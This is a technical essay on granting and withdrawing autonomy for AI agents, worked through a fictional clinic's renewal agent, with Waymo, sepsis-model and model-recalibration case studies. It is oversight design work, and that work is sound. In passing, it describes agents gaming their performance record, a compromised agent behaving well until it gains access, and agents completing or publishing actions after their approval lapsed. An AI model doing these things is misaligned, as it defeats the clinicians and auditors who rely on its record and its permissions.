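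A permission can also go out of date even if every action stays within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang list six overlapping kinds of change to watch for. The clinic examples below are invented.

| What changes | Example at the clinic | Zhang and Zhang's typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The supplier replaces the model or edits its instructions | Measure the agent again, and continue only if the permission allowed for such a change |
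| Capability | The agent gets a new tool or login | Recalculate its permissions, then reduce them or ask for a new, limited one |
| Delegation | The agent hands part of a task to another agent | Give the other agent only what that part requires |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting an order to sending it | Require separate permission for the new phase |
| Trust context | Text from a patient's message becomes a standing instruction in the agent's memory | Track where text came from, limit what the agent can store, and review high-impact actions |
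| Enforcement | Someone disables the dose check | Block the agent, and allow such changes only from outside its control |

The fourth kind is easy to miss because the agent, its tools and its instructions stay the same, and only the consequences of its next action differ.

Many proposals let an agent earn more freedom through good performance. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling, but they don't let good performance raise the ceiling itself, because an agent can influence its own record. The clinic's agent could build up 960 clean renewals by escalating every difficult request, and an agent under an attacker's control could behave well until it had the permissions the attacker wanted. If good behaviour alone can eventually earn full access, the clinic can't guarantee any lower limit, even on the first day.

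To guarantee a lower limit, the clinic has to require something the agent can't produce, such as a clinician's signature or an outside evaluation. The agent's record is still useful for choosing a level below the ceiling. If the record is misleading, the ceiling limits the damage.

Zhang and Zhang also warn that an agent's permissions tend to grow, because evidence accumulates and nobody has a reason to give up a permission already earned. They suggest removing any that the agent hasn't used for a while. Their paper has no experiments, and they leave open how to choose the ceiling. The guarantee is of little use if the ceiling is too high, but a ceiling that is too low interrupts useful work.

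### Scales of autonomy

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role. At the first and lowest level, the user is an operator who does the planning and asks the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, and at the third, a consultant who advises while the agent leads. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can watch the agent and shut it off but can't otherwise intervene.

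The same arrangement can have different numbers on different scales. Having a clinician approve every renewal is level 2 on the clinic's scale and A2 on Shajari's, which runs from A0 to A4, but the nearest role in the essay is level 4. A contract or audit report should therefore describe what the agent may do instead of giving only a number.

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Evaluators would find a suitable level by first running the agent without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeded often enough. The clinic would still have to decide what success rate is high enough, and it can use the cost rule to do so.

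### One level for the agent, or one for each kind of action

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that gives the whole agent one level of autonomy. The agent gets a score out of 100 for the accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency of its last 50 actions. New agents can only read and list data. Agents that score above 90 are in the top tier, where they have "full access" and people check their work only afterwards.

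An agent can have a high overall score despite a serious weakness. Safety counts for 20% of the total, so an agent that scored 60 for safety and 100 for everything else would average 92, enough to stay in the top tier. AWS prevents this with a separate minimum for safety. The number of actions is a harder problem, because even 50 actions without an error leave an error rate of 5.8% plausible, nearly 19 times the clinic's limit, and most of those actions might have been simple lookups. The design also lacks the fixed ceiling that Zhang and Zhang call for, because good scores can lead to full access.

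The alternative is to set a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a software team that lets its agent install minor updates to outside code without approval, because automated tests are good enough to catch problems. For any change to the login system, a person has to approve the plan first and review each step. The team writes these decisions down and revises them as results come in. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also sets a level for each skill. An agent moves up only if there is evidence that it is competent in that skill and a person's authorisation is on record. The system moves it down automatically if quality falls.

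Separate levels suit the clinic better, since success with one drug is little evidence of success with another that has different risks. But they require 960 clean cases for each of the four drugs, or 3,840 requests in total, which would take almost ten months. The clinic could shorten this by starting with the most common drug and keeping the other three at the approval level.

Checking each action separately can also miss dangerous combinations. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to select an unreviewed version of a program and to send customers to whichever version is selected. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they release unreviewed code. Zhu and Wang's software checks each new plan against the whole task. It prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 test cases and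 completed all 48 matching harmless ones, though only in settings where the researchers had defined every relevant action and state in advance. At the clinic, two blood-pressure drugs that are each safe to renew can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level when taken together, so the final check should cover everything the patient takes.

### Stepping down quickly and restoring slowly

Most of these designs reduce permission faster than they restore it, for reasons the clinic's costs illustrate. Suppose its agent normally gets 0.1% of cases wrong, but after a warning the clinic suspects the rate may have risen to 2%. If the warning is false, a month of needless approvals costs an extra $3.40 per request, or $1,360 in total. If it is true, letting the agent act alone for another month costs an extra $27 per request, or $10,800. The clinic should therefore require approvals whenever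 it thinks the warning has more than about an 11% chance of being true.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, requires an agent to complete at least three work cycles at the first level before it can move up, then five at the second and eight at the third, with no critical errors during the evaluation period. The agent moves down immediately after a critical error, if its error rate stays above the threshold for two cycles in a row, or if the team no longer has enough people to check its work. Any team member can move it down without formal approval.

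These waiting periods measure time and provide little information about what the agent did. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, instead requires evidence from rare operating conditions before an agent gets more autonomy. A thousand easy renewals would give the clinic little evidence of how the agent handles patients with weak kidneys. The clinic could require a minimum number of such patients among the 960 cases, or test the agent silently on their old requests.

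An agent whose score is close to a threshold could keep moving between tiers. AWS prevents this by making the score for entering a tier five points higher than the score for staying in it. The third tier starts at 71, so an agent needs 76 to enter but stays until it falls below 71. The gap spares staff from constantly changing how they work, but it doesn't make 50 actions any better as evidence.

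Under HAIF's two-cycle rule, a problem must persist before it triggers a response. Suppose the clinic checks for drift every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 60% chance of detecting a real problem. If it acts on the first alarm, it will respond to a false one every 20 months on average. If it waits for two in a row, that will happen only every 35 years, but the average time to detect a real problem rises from 1.7 months to 4.4. At $10,800 a month, the extra delay costs about $30,000, compared with $1,360 for a month of needless approvals. On these figures, the clinic should act on the first alarm.

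Waiting makes more sense when errors do little harm or a signal is ambiguous. Shajari suggests recording an isolated minor anomaly and looking for confirmation, but acting immediately on a credible, severe one. He also points out that attackers could set off alarms deliberately to get the agent restricted. Someone who sent the clinic hundreds of strange messages might force clinicians to handle all its renewals again. The clinic could escalate those messages without reducing the agent's permissions for everyone else.

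### When a signal is missing

A drift monitor raises no alarms if it has crashed or if it has found nothing wrong. The clinic can tell these cases apart only if the monitor regularly records that it has run. Every signal therefore needs a time stamp and a maximum age, after which the harness treats it as missing.

Zhu and Wang's software returns "Indeterminate" when it can't determine whether a change of plan is acceptable, and the change takes effect only if the software returns "Allow". In Shajari's design, the component that enforces permissions blocks the action or requests a full new decision if it can't confirm that its information is recent enough. Both designs can stop an acceptable action because they prioritize keeping unchecked actions from going through.

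The clinic can limit the restriction to what the missing signal covers. A missing kidney result affects one patient, so only that request goes to a clinician. If the drift chart hasn't updated for two days, nobody would know if the agent's performance had changed, so it should only make proposals, whoever the patient is. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that incomplete evidence can block legitimate work. The clinic has to get a blocked request to a person promptly, because a patient who runs out of tablets can come to harm too.

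### The case against tight control

Restricting an agent can hurt people in ways that are harder to see than the agent's errors. A wrong renewal is recorded under the agent's name, but if a patient misses four days of tablets because her request was waiting for approval, people may not realize that the delay was the cause. A clinic that counts only the agent's errors will therefore tend to restrict it too much.

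Reviews also delay other patients. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of tying up a busy reviewer in its version of the cost rule, so only riskier drafts justify a review when the queue is long. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time reviewers are busy. Raising *u* from 80% to 90% more than doubles the average wait. If the delay from each review costs other patients an average of $3, the full cost of a review is $8 and the limit for acting alone rises from 0.31% to 0.5%.

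The delays also fall mostly on patients who were missing from the tests. The 82-year-old woman waits for a clinician every time, and so do patients with rare combinations of conditions, who may need their drugs most. The clinic should test the agent on these patients first, even though testing it on the most common kind of patient would free more clinician time. The agent still shouldn't act for them until the clinic has that evidence.

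Another objection is that a detailed permission system may be impossible to check. Shajari's description of an agent's permissions has eleven parts, including the permitted actions, spending limits, approval requirements and expiry. If each part had only three settings, there would be 177,147 combinations. The software also needs a list of which evidence depends on which conditions, and Shajari acknowledges that his tests don't show whether that list is complete. An auditor could confirm that the software followed its rules and still miss a dangerous gap in them.

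The clinic can avoid much of this complexity by letting each signal set a maximum level and using the lowest. AWS does something similar when several agents pass a task along, by giving the action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. The clinic's rules for one drug might look like this:

| Signal | Result | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Written conditions | All true | 4: acts alone |
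| | Any false or unknown | 2: proposes only |
| Check for unusual cases | Not flagged | 4: acts alone |
| | Flagged | 2: proposes only |
| Drift chart | Updated in the past two days, no alarm | 4: acts alone |
| | Alarm, or no recent update | 2: proposes only |
| Serious errors | None under investigation | 4: acts alone |
| | One under investigation | 1: no action |
| Clean cases for this drug | At least 960 | 4: acts alone |
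| | Fewer than 960 | 2: proposes only |

These signals can combine in 32 ways, but an auditor has to check only ten lines and confirm that the software picks the lowest level. A good result on one line can't cancel out a bad result on another, so a long clean record doesn't help a patient outside the tested age range get an automatic renewal. The rule is crude, because two weak warnings together count for no more than one. If the clinic finds an especially dangerous pair of warnings, it can add a line for it.

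## Withdrawing permission while the agent is at work

When a warning lowers the agent's permission level, the new level applies from its next decision. By then, the agent may have approved orders that haven't gone out, and it may be halfway through a request. Some patients may be waiting for an answer that now has to come from a clinician. The agent hasn't safely stopped until the clinic has dealt with all of these.

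### Approvals that outlive the permission

At 10:00, the clinic's agent approves a renewal and queues it for the pharmacy. At 10:02, the drift chart raises an alarm, and the agent may now only propose renewals. At 10:03, the program that empties the queue sends the approved renewal, although the agent no longer has permission to approve it.

Shajari prevents this by giving the agent's permissions a version number, which goes up by one whenever they change. Each order carries the number that was current when it was approved. Just before the order takes effect, software compares that number with the current one. An order stamped 7 fails the check if the current number is 8, and it then needs a completely new decision.

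Shajari tested this in the share-trading prototype by approving an order under version 1 and then moving the market into an unfamiliar state. This change cut the agent's permissions and started version 2. The local gateway refused the old order, and the simulated broker never received it. After an irrelevant change, the version number stayed the same and the order went through. The test sent the old order directly to the gateway rather than through a real queue.

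A single version number covers everything the agent may do, so if the clinic restricted one drug, waiting orders for the other three would also need new approval. The number also doesn't reflect changes that affect a single order, such as a clinician withdrawing her consent to one renewal. Shajari proposes a second version number for those changes, but the prototype doesn't have one.

The harder problem starts when an order leaves the clinic. If the gateway checks an order, the alarm sounds a second later and the pharmacy accepts the order a second after that, the check was correct but the order was out of date on arrival. Shajari compares several places to put the final check. For the clinic, they would work like this:

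| Where the final check happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the agent's request is approved | The permission can lapse while the order is in the queue |
| In the clinic's software, just before sending | The permission can lapse before the pharmacy accepts the order |
| In the pharmacy's system, as part of accepting the order | The pharmacy's copy of the current number may be out of date |
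| In the same database step as the change, for the clinic's own records | The permission can lapse only after the change is complete |

Once the pharmacy has accepted an order, issuing a new version number can't recall it. The clinic can ask the pharmacy to cancel, but the pharmacy may already have handed over the tablets.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) offers a compromise for outside services that can't follow every change. The approving service issues a permit for one exact action, and the receiving service uses it up as it makes the change. If someone withdraws the approval, the permit still works until it expires, so it should expire quickly. In tests on cloud servers, with 16 workers changing separate records at once, about 96% of actions finished in time when permits lasted a tenth of a second, and more than 99% did when permits lasted three tenths.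 The risky period can therefore be very short, but only if the pharmacy agrees to check the permits.

### Whether the agent notices

An agent could stop by itself if it noticed that its approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to simulated services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool to check the status at any time.

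The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but unauthorised.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
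| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked some of them.

The "no signal" results make the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of their tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of them. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with notices happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which nearly always used it.

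No agent can detect a change that happens after its last turn. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it. In 23 runs, the data changed after the model had requested an action, and LangChain carried out the approved action without checking again or returning to the model. All 28 actions in those runs were unauthorised. In matching runs, Santos-Grueiro added a check at the moment of execution, and it refused all 28 actions.

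An agent's own actions can also make its approvals out of date. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket together, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. At the clinic, renewing one drug could alter the medication list that a clinician had relied on when approving another.

The clinic should therefore send notices but not depend on them. The pharmacy link has to reject an out-of-date order whether or not the agent has noticed that it is out of date. A rejection is also more useful if the agent has a permitted alternative. In a set of programming tasks, GPT, Sonnet and Fable lost approval to publish code to the live system. Without an approval check, they published it there in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests, so a success score would not have revealed the problem. With the check, they never did.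 In 11 of 12 runs, they published it to a separately approved test area instead, as instructed, and in the other they stopped.

The check can be too strict. When Santos-Grueiro tied approval to a whole record, a change to a field the agent had never read was enough to block its action. The clinic should tie approval to the facts that matter to the renewal, so that a corrected phone number doesn't stop it.

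### Stopping partway through a task

Stopping an agent immediately can leave a patient worse off. Suppose a renewal involves closing the old prescription and then issuing a new one. If the agent stops between these steps, the patient has no valid prescription.

SAE J3016, the driving-automation standard, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The right condition depends on the situation. A car with a serious steering fault may have to stop in its lane, while one that can still drive safely might leave the road or return to its depot.

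The clinic can plan the same way by choosing, for each point in a task, the state that would do the least harm until a clinician arrives.

| Where the agent stopped | What should happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It was reading the record or drafting an order | Freeze the task and pass the draft to a clinician | Nothing outside the agent has changed |
| An approved order is in the queue | Freeze the order | The approval is out of date |
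| It had closed the old prescription but not issued the new one | Reverse the step by reopening the old prescription | The patient would otherwise have none |
| It had sent the order but not recorded it | Complete the record | A clinician might otherwise issue a duplicate |
| The pharmacy has accepted the order | Ask the pharmacy to hold it until a clinician has looked | The clinic can no longer stop it alone |

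Ordinary code with its own narrow permissions should carry out these steps. If the agent chose which tasks to finish, it would be using the judgment the clinic had just stopped trusting. Each frozen request also needs a deadline based on when the patient's tablets run out.

A fixed stopping rule can do harm if it ignores the situation. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but not with a person under the car. At the clinic, reopening an old prescription would be wrong if the drug had just been recalled, so the code has to check for a recall first.

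### When reviewers can't keep up

A person must review every frozen or refused request, and there may not be enough reviewers. A larger service might run the same agent on 1,000 requests a day, with reviewers who can handle 150. The agent normally escalates 10%, or 100 requests. If that rises to 40%, reviewers receive 400 requests a day and leave 250 of them unreviewed.

After five days, the backlog is 1,250 requests, more than eight days of work. Even if escalations then return to 100 a day, the reviewers have time for only 50 extra requests a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 25 days. If patients ask for a renewal a week before their tablets run out and reviewers work in order of arrival, patients who ask on the fifth day will start to run out before anyone reaches them. Putting the most urgent requests first helps for a while, but it doesn't increase the number of requests the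 reviewers can handle each day.

This service can escalate at most 15% of requests without falling behind. At the 28% escalation rate in Utah's pilot, it would be 130 reviews short each day. Limiting the whole agent to proposals would send reviewers all 1,000 daily requests. Before the service lets the agent act alone, it therefore needs a plan for handling the extra reviews, such as clinicians on call or a short emergency supply for drugs where a week's delay in review is unlikely to do harm.

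Escalations often come at once because one event can put many cases outside familiar conditions. A power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

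According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

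According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but the filing counts stops, and one car can stop several times. The surge also affected city dispatchers trying to fix the problem. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

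A state that is safe in one case may not be safe in hundreds at once. Waiting for confirmation is cautious for a single robotaxi, but it became a hazard when many waited at busy junctions. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving them in a particular order.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each confirmation took 30 seconds, they could handle just under three requests per car per hour. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but during a blackout a car can reach three junctions without working traffic lights within minutes.

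Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue by letting the cars make more decisions without help, which is reasonable only if they have a good record at dark traffic signals. A clinic should likewise use its test results to decide in advance which checks it could relax when it is overloaded.

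### The people who take over

After a step-down, clinicians see more of the agent's drafts just when the drafts are least trustworthy. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when their own judgment would have been better, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

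Clinicians can also lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

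The clinic can reduce automation bias by hiding the agent's recommendation until the clinician has recorded a decision. But by the clinic's earlier figures, handling a request without the agent takes a clinician three times as long as approving a draft, so reviewers who could approve 150 drafts a day could make only 50 decisions this way. Deciding the random sample of requests unaided helps clinicians maintain their skills, provided that the work rotates among everyone who might have to take over.

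### A hospital that switched off its alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision. Its head, Karandeep Singh, also studied the alerts, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, advise hospitals to set up such a committee, with members who understand both the system and how clinicians use it.

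Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The share of patients with an alert gave an earlier warning than the number of alerts. Two weeks after the first case, the hospitals had only 9% more alerts than in the earlier period, because they had emptied many of their beds. But the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 15%. A clinic that tracks escalations should likewise divide them by the number of requests.

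Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The committee could still reasonably pause the alerts, because staff had limited time to respond and the hospital had designed its response for bacterial sepsis. The hospital also had an easy fallback, since nurses and doctors were already caring for every patient. If an agent has replaced the people who did the work, there is no such fallback unless the deployer keeps one ready.

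### A drill for auditors

An auditor can test the whole sequence with a fictional patient. The pharmacy has to know about the drill and must not fill the patient's orders. The patient is 60 and meets all the clinic's conditions, so the agent approves a renewal and puts it in the queue. The auditor then adds a new kidney result of 38, below the clinic's limit of 45, and starts a stopwatch.

The clinic would probably fail its first drill. Its harness checks the kidney result before the agent starts and only the order and the number of steps just before sending, so the order would go out. Once the clinic has added a second kidney check at the moment of sending, a successful drill might look like this:

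| Time since the new result | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The harness finds that the kidney condition is false | Log of condition checks |
| 21 seconds | The harness cancels the approval | Permission log |
| 45 seconds | The pharmacy link refuses the queued order | Logs at the clinic and the pharmacy |
| 70 seconds | The old prescription is open again and the request is with a clinician | Patient record and review queue |
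| 3 hours 40 minutes | A clinician opens the request | Review log |
| 4 hours | The patient has an answer | Message log |

These times are invented, but the auditor should expect a similar gap between the response times of the software and the people. After 45 seconds the order can no longer do harm, but the patient waits four hours for a decision. The clinic should set a time limit for each step before the drill, including the wait for a clinician.

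The auditor should also test a step-down of the whole agent by triggering the drift alarm on a busy morning and counting the orders that still go out. Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. With the same delay, a service that handles 1,000 requests in a ten-hour day would process about 92 more before it acted. The auditor should start another drill when the reviewers already have a full queue, and record how long the most urgent patient waits.

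## Repairing the model and restoring permission

After a step-down, clinicians have to approve or handle requests until the clinic has found the fault, repaired it and shown that the repair works. Faults in the risk model are the easiest to repair, because researchers have compared several methods on clinical models.

### Four repairs for a risk model

The smallest repair adds the same amount, *a*, to the log-odds of every prediction. The next smallest also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, *b*:

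$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + \text{logit}(p) \qquad\qquad \text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

The clinic can estimate *a* and *b* from recent predictions and outcomes, using the same equation it uses to measure calibration. In the university lecture *Updating risk prediction models*, Feng points out that these repairs work even on a model whose workings are hidden.

EuroSCORE's average prediction had reached 7.6% when actual mortality was 2.8%. The shift needed is roughly the difference between the two on the log-odds scale:

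$$a \approx \text{logit}(0.028) - \text{logit}(0.076) = -3.55 + 2.50 = -1.05$$

This multiplies every patient's odds of death by 0.35. A prediction of 20% has odds of 0.25, which fall to about 0.087, so the new prediction is about 8%.

The shift of −1.05 is approximate because it treats every patient as average. Suppose 90% of patients had a predicted risk of 2% and the other 10% had a risk of 58%, which also averages 7.6%. Shifting every patient's log-odds by −1.05 would lower the average only to 3.9%. The right shift would be about −1.48, which would turn a prediction of 20% into about 5%. Statistical software finds the right shift by searching for the value that makes the predicted risks add up to the actual number of deaths.

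The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, a prediction of 5% becomes 8.7% and one of 80% becomes 75%. Neither repair changes how the model ranks patients, so neither can fix a poor ranking.

To improve the ranking, the clinic has to re-estimate the coefficients, the weights the model gives to its inputs. In *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) describe a version that re-estimates only the coefficients that have clearly changed. The largest repair also adds new predictors. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated the arrival of a new treatment. In one set of simulations, models that took the treatment into account had c-statistics 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the unchanged model.

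### Choosing the smallest repair that works

Researchers should measure how well a model does on the new patients before changing it, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the repair helped.

A larger repair always fits the recent patients at least as well as a smaller one, but some of the improvement may be due to chance. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes three tests, carried out in order. Each test compares how probable the observed outcomes are under two versions of the model, adjusting for the number of values each version re-estimates.

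1. Compare a full refit with the original model. If the refit isn't significantly better, keep the original.
2. Compare the refit with the original after an intercept shift. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the shift.
3. Compare the refit with the original after correcting both intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the correction. Otherwise, use the refit.

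Running three separate tests would give three chances of a needless update. In simulations, the ordered procedure kept the rate of needless updates between 5% and 8%, close to the intended 5%.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is slow-growing enough to be harmless. Such cancers made up 20% of the original data, which came from 409 hospital patients, but 49% of the new data, which came from 278 men whose cancer was found by screening. The original model's predictions for the new group were far too low (intercept 2.58), but its slope was almost perfect (1.01). The refit model was much better than the original but not significantly better than the shifted one (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the shifted model. This was a good choice because the refit model would have had a slope of about 0.86 on new patients.

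In two other examples, with 822 brain-injury patients and 2,019 children with fever, the procedure chose a full refit, which raised the c-statistic by only 0.01 in each case. With enough patients, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to affect many decisions.

These tests are designed for logistic regression, but Davis and colleagues devised a procedure that also works for other models, such as random forests. As Feng describes it, the procedure compares the prediction error of each possible repair with that of the most thorough one, usually a new model. It then picks the simplest repair that isn't significantly worse. When there are few recent cases, hardly any differences are significant, so the procedure may choose a repair that is too simple.

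Davis and colleagues later combined this method with continuous monitoring of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, the model needed only one refit and two recalibrations in six years, and the updated model was better calibrated than the original.

### When updating helps and when it does harm

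*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) used records from 10,948 lung transplants to replay six years of updates to a model that predicts death within a year. It tested each updated model on the next group of patients. The table shows how often closed testing selected each repair.

| Time between updates | No change | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
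|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 years | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Shifting the intercept every quarter worked better than closed testing. It lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113, compared with 0.116 for closed testing. Refitting every quarter left the score at 0.118 and gave a calibration slope of 0.02, which means the predictions were far too extreme. Each quarter had about 60 deaths, too few to estimate 15 values reliably.

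The shift suited these patients because mortality had fallen overall from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%. It might work less well where the effects of individual risk factors had changed. The replay also used each patient's one-year outcome to update the model for patients treated in the next quarter. In real use, each repair would have had to wait about a year longer for those outcomes.

Updating can also make a good model worse. In one of Tanner and colleagues' simulations, the risk of an event stayed constant. All the updated models ranked patients about as well as the unchanged one but were less well calibrated, because each update had adjusted the model to chance variation.

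Tanner and colleagues also tested repairs on British data about the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19. After an intercept shift based on data from August to October 2020, the model's calibration intercept for the next three months was 3.16, which means deaths were about 24 times as common as predicted. They were about 1.75 times as common as the unchanged model predicted. The shift had fitted the model to a quiet autumn just before a winter wave. The refitted model was well calibrated that winter, probably because it added local infection rates as a predictor.

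Simple repairs worked better for the New York survival models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*. The threshold for an update was an average calibration error of 0.03, or three percentage points, in the latest 2,000 patients. For the main model, correcting the intercept and slope reduced the overall error from 0.119 to 0.016, and shifting the intercept alone reduced it to 0.021. The AUC barely changed. These models covered patients already in hospital, whose risk of death probably changed less abruptly than the general public's risk of catching COVID-19 and dying from it.

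Repairs are also less reliable when the model has already influenced the data. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* describes a simulation in which clinicians acted on a model's predictions and prevented some deaths. After researchers retrained the model once on the resulting records, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classed as low-risk. The clinic should therefore give extra weight to the random sample of requests that clinicians decide without the agent.

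### What a clinic can repair in an agent

The clinic can't usually refit the language model in its agent, but it can build and recalibrate a separate error predictor, a small model that uses facts such as how many drugs the patient takes and how many tool calls failed to estimate the chance that a draft is wrong. The clinic can also change the agent's instructions or tools, narrow the validated conditions, or replace the language model. Each change leaves different parts of the old evidence valid.

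| Change | Old evidence that still applies | What the clinic has to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the error predictor | The agent's results on past requests, and how well the predictor ranks drafts | Whether the new probabilities are right, and the error rate among drafts the predictor now lets through |
| Narrow the validated conditions | Results for patients inside the new limits | Whether enough tested cases remain |
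| Change the instructions or a tool | The risk model's calibration, if its inputs are the same, and how well clinicians catch planted errors | The agent's error rate, from the first case |
| Replace the language model | The risk model's calibration, if its inputs are the same | The agent's error rate, its step-by-step monitor, and how well clinicians catch the new model's kinds of error |

Even an instruction that seems minor can justify new tests, since a request to be less wordy made Claude Code's work worse. After any of these changes, the clinic can still use its old requests as test questions, but it can't count the old agent's correct answers as the new agent's.

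Narrowing the conditions is the quickest repair, but it can make the remaining record look too good. Suppose clinicians found three serious errors in 1,200 requests, all in patients with kidney results between 45 and 50. If the clinic excludes all 240 requests from patients in that range, it has exactly the 960 clean cases it needs. Weak kidneys might explain the errors, but there are so many ways to divide patients that someone could nearly always find a limit that excludes three errors, even random ones. The clinic should use the new limit straight away but test it on new requests before letting the agent act alone again.

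### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier's update can change the agent without the clinic doing anything. The new model may be better on average but worse in some respect, as GPT-6.2 Astra was with guessing. The clinic's 960 clean cases came from the old version, so condition 7 of its applicability statement becomes false, and the agent is then only allowed to propose renewals.

By the clinic's earlier figures, requiring approvals is worthwhile, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, if there is more than about an 11% chance that the error rate has risen to 2%. The clinic can't rule out a chance that high without testing the new version.

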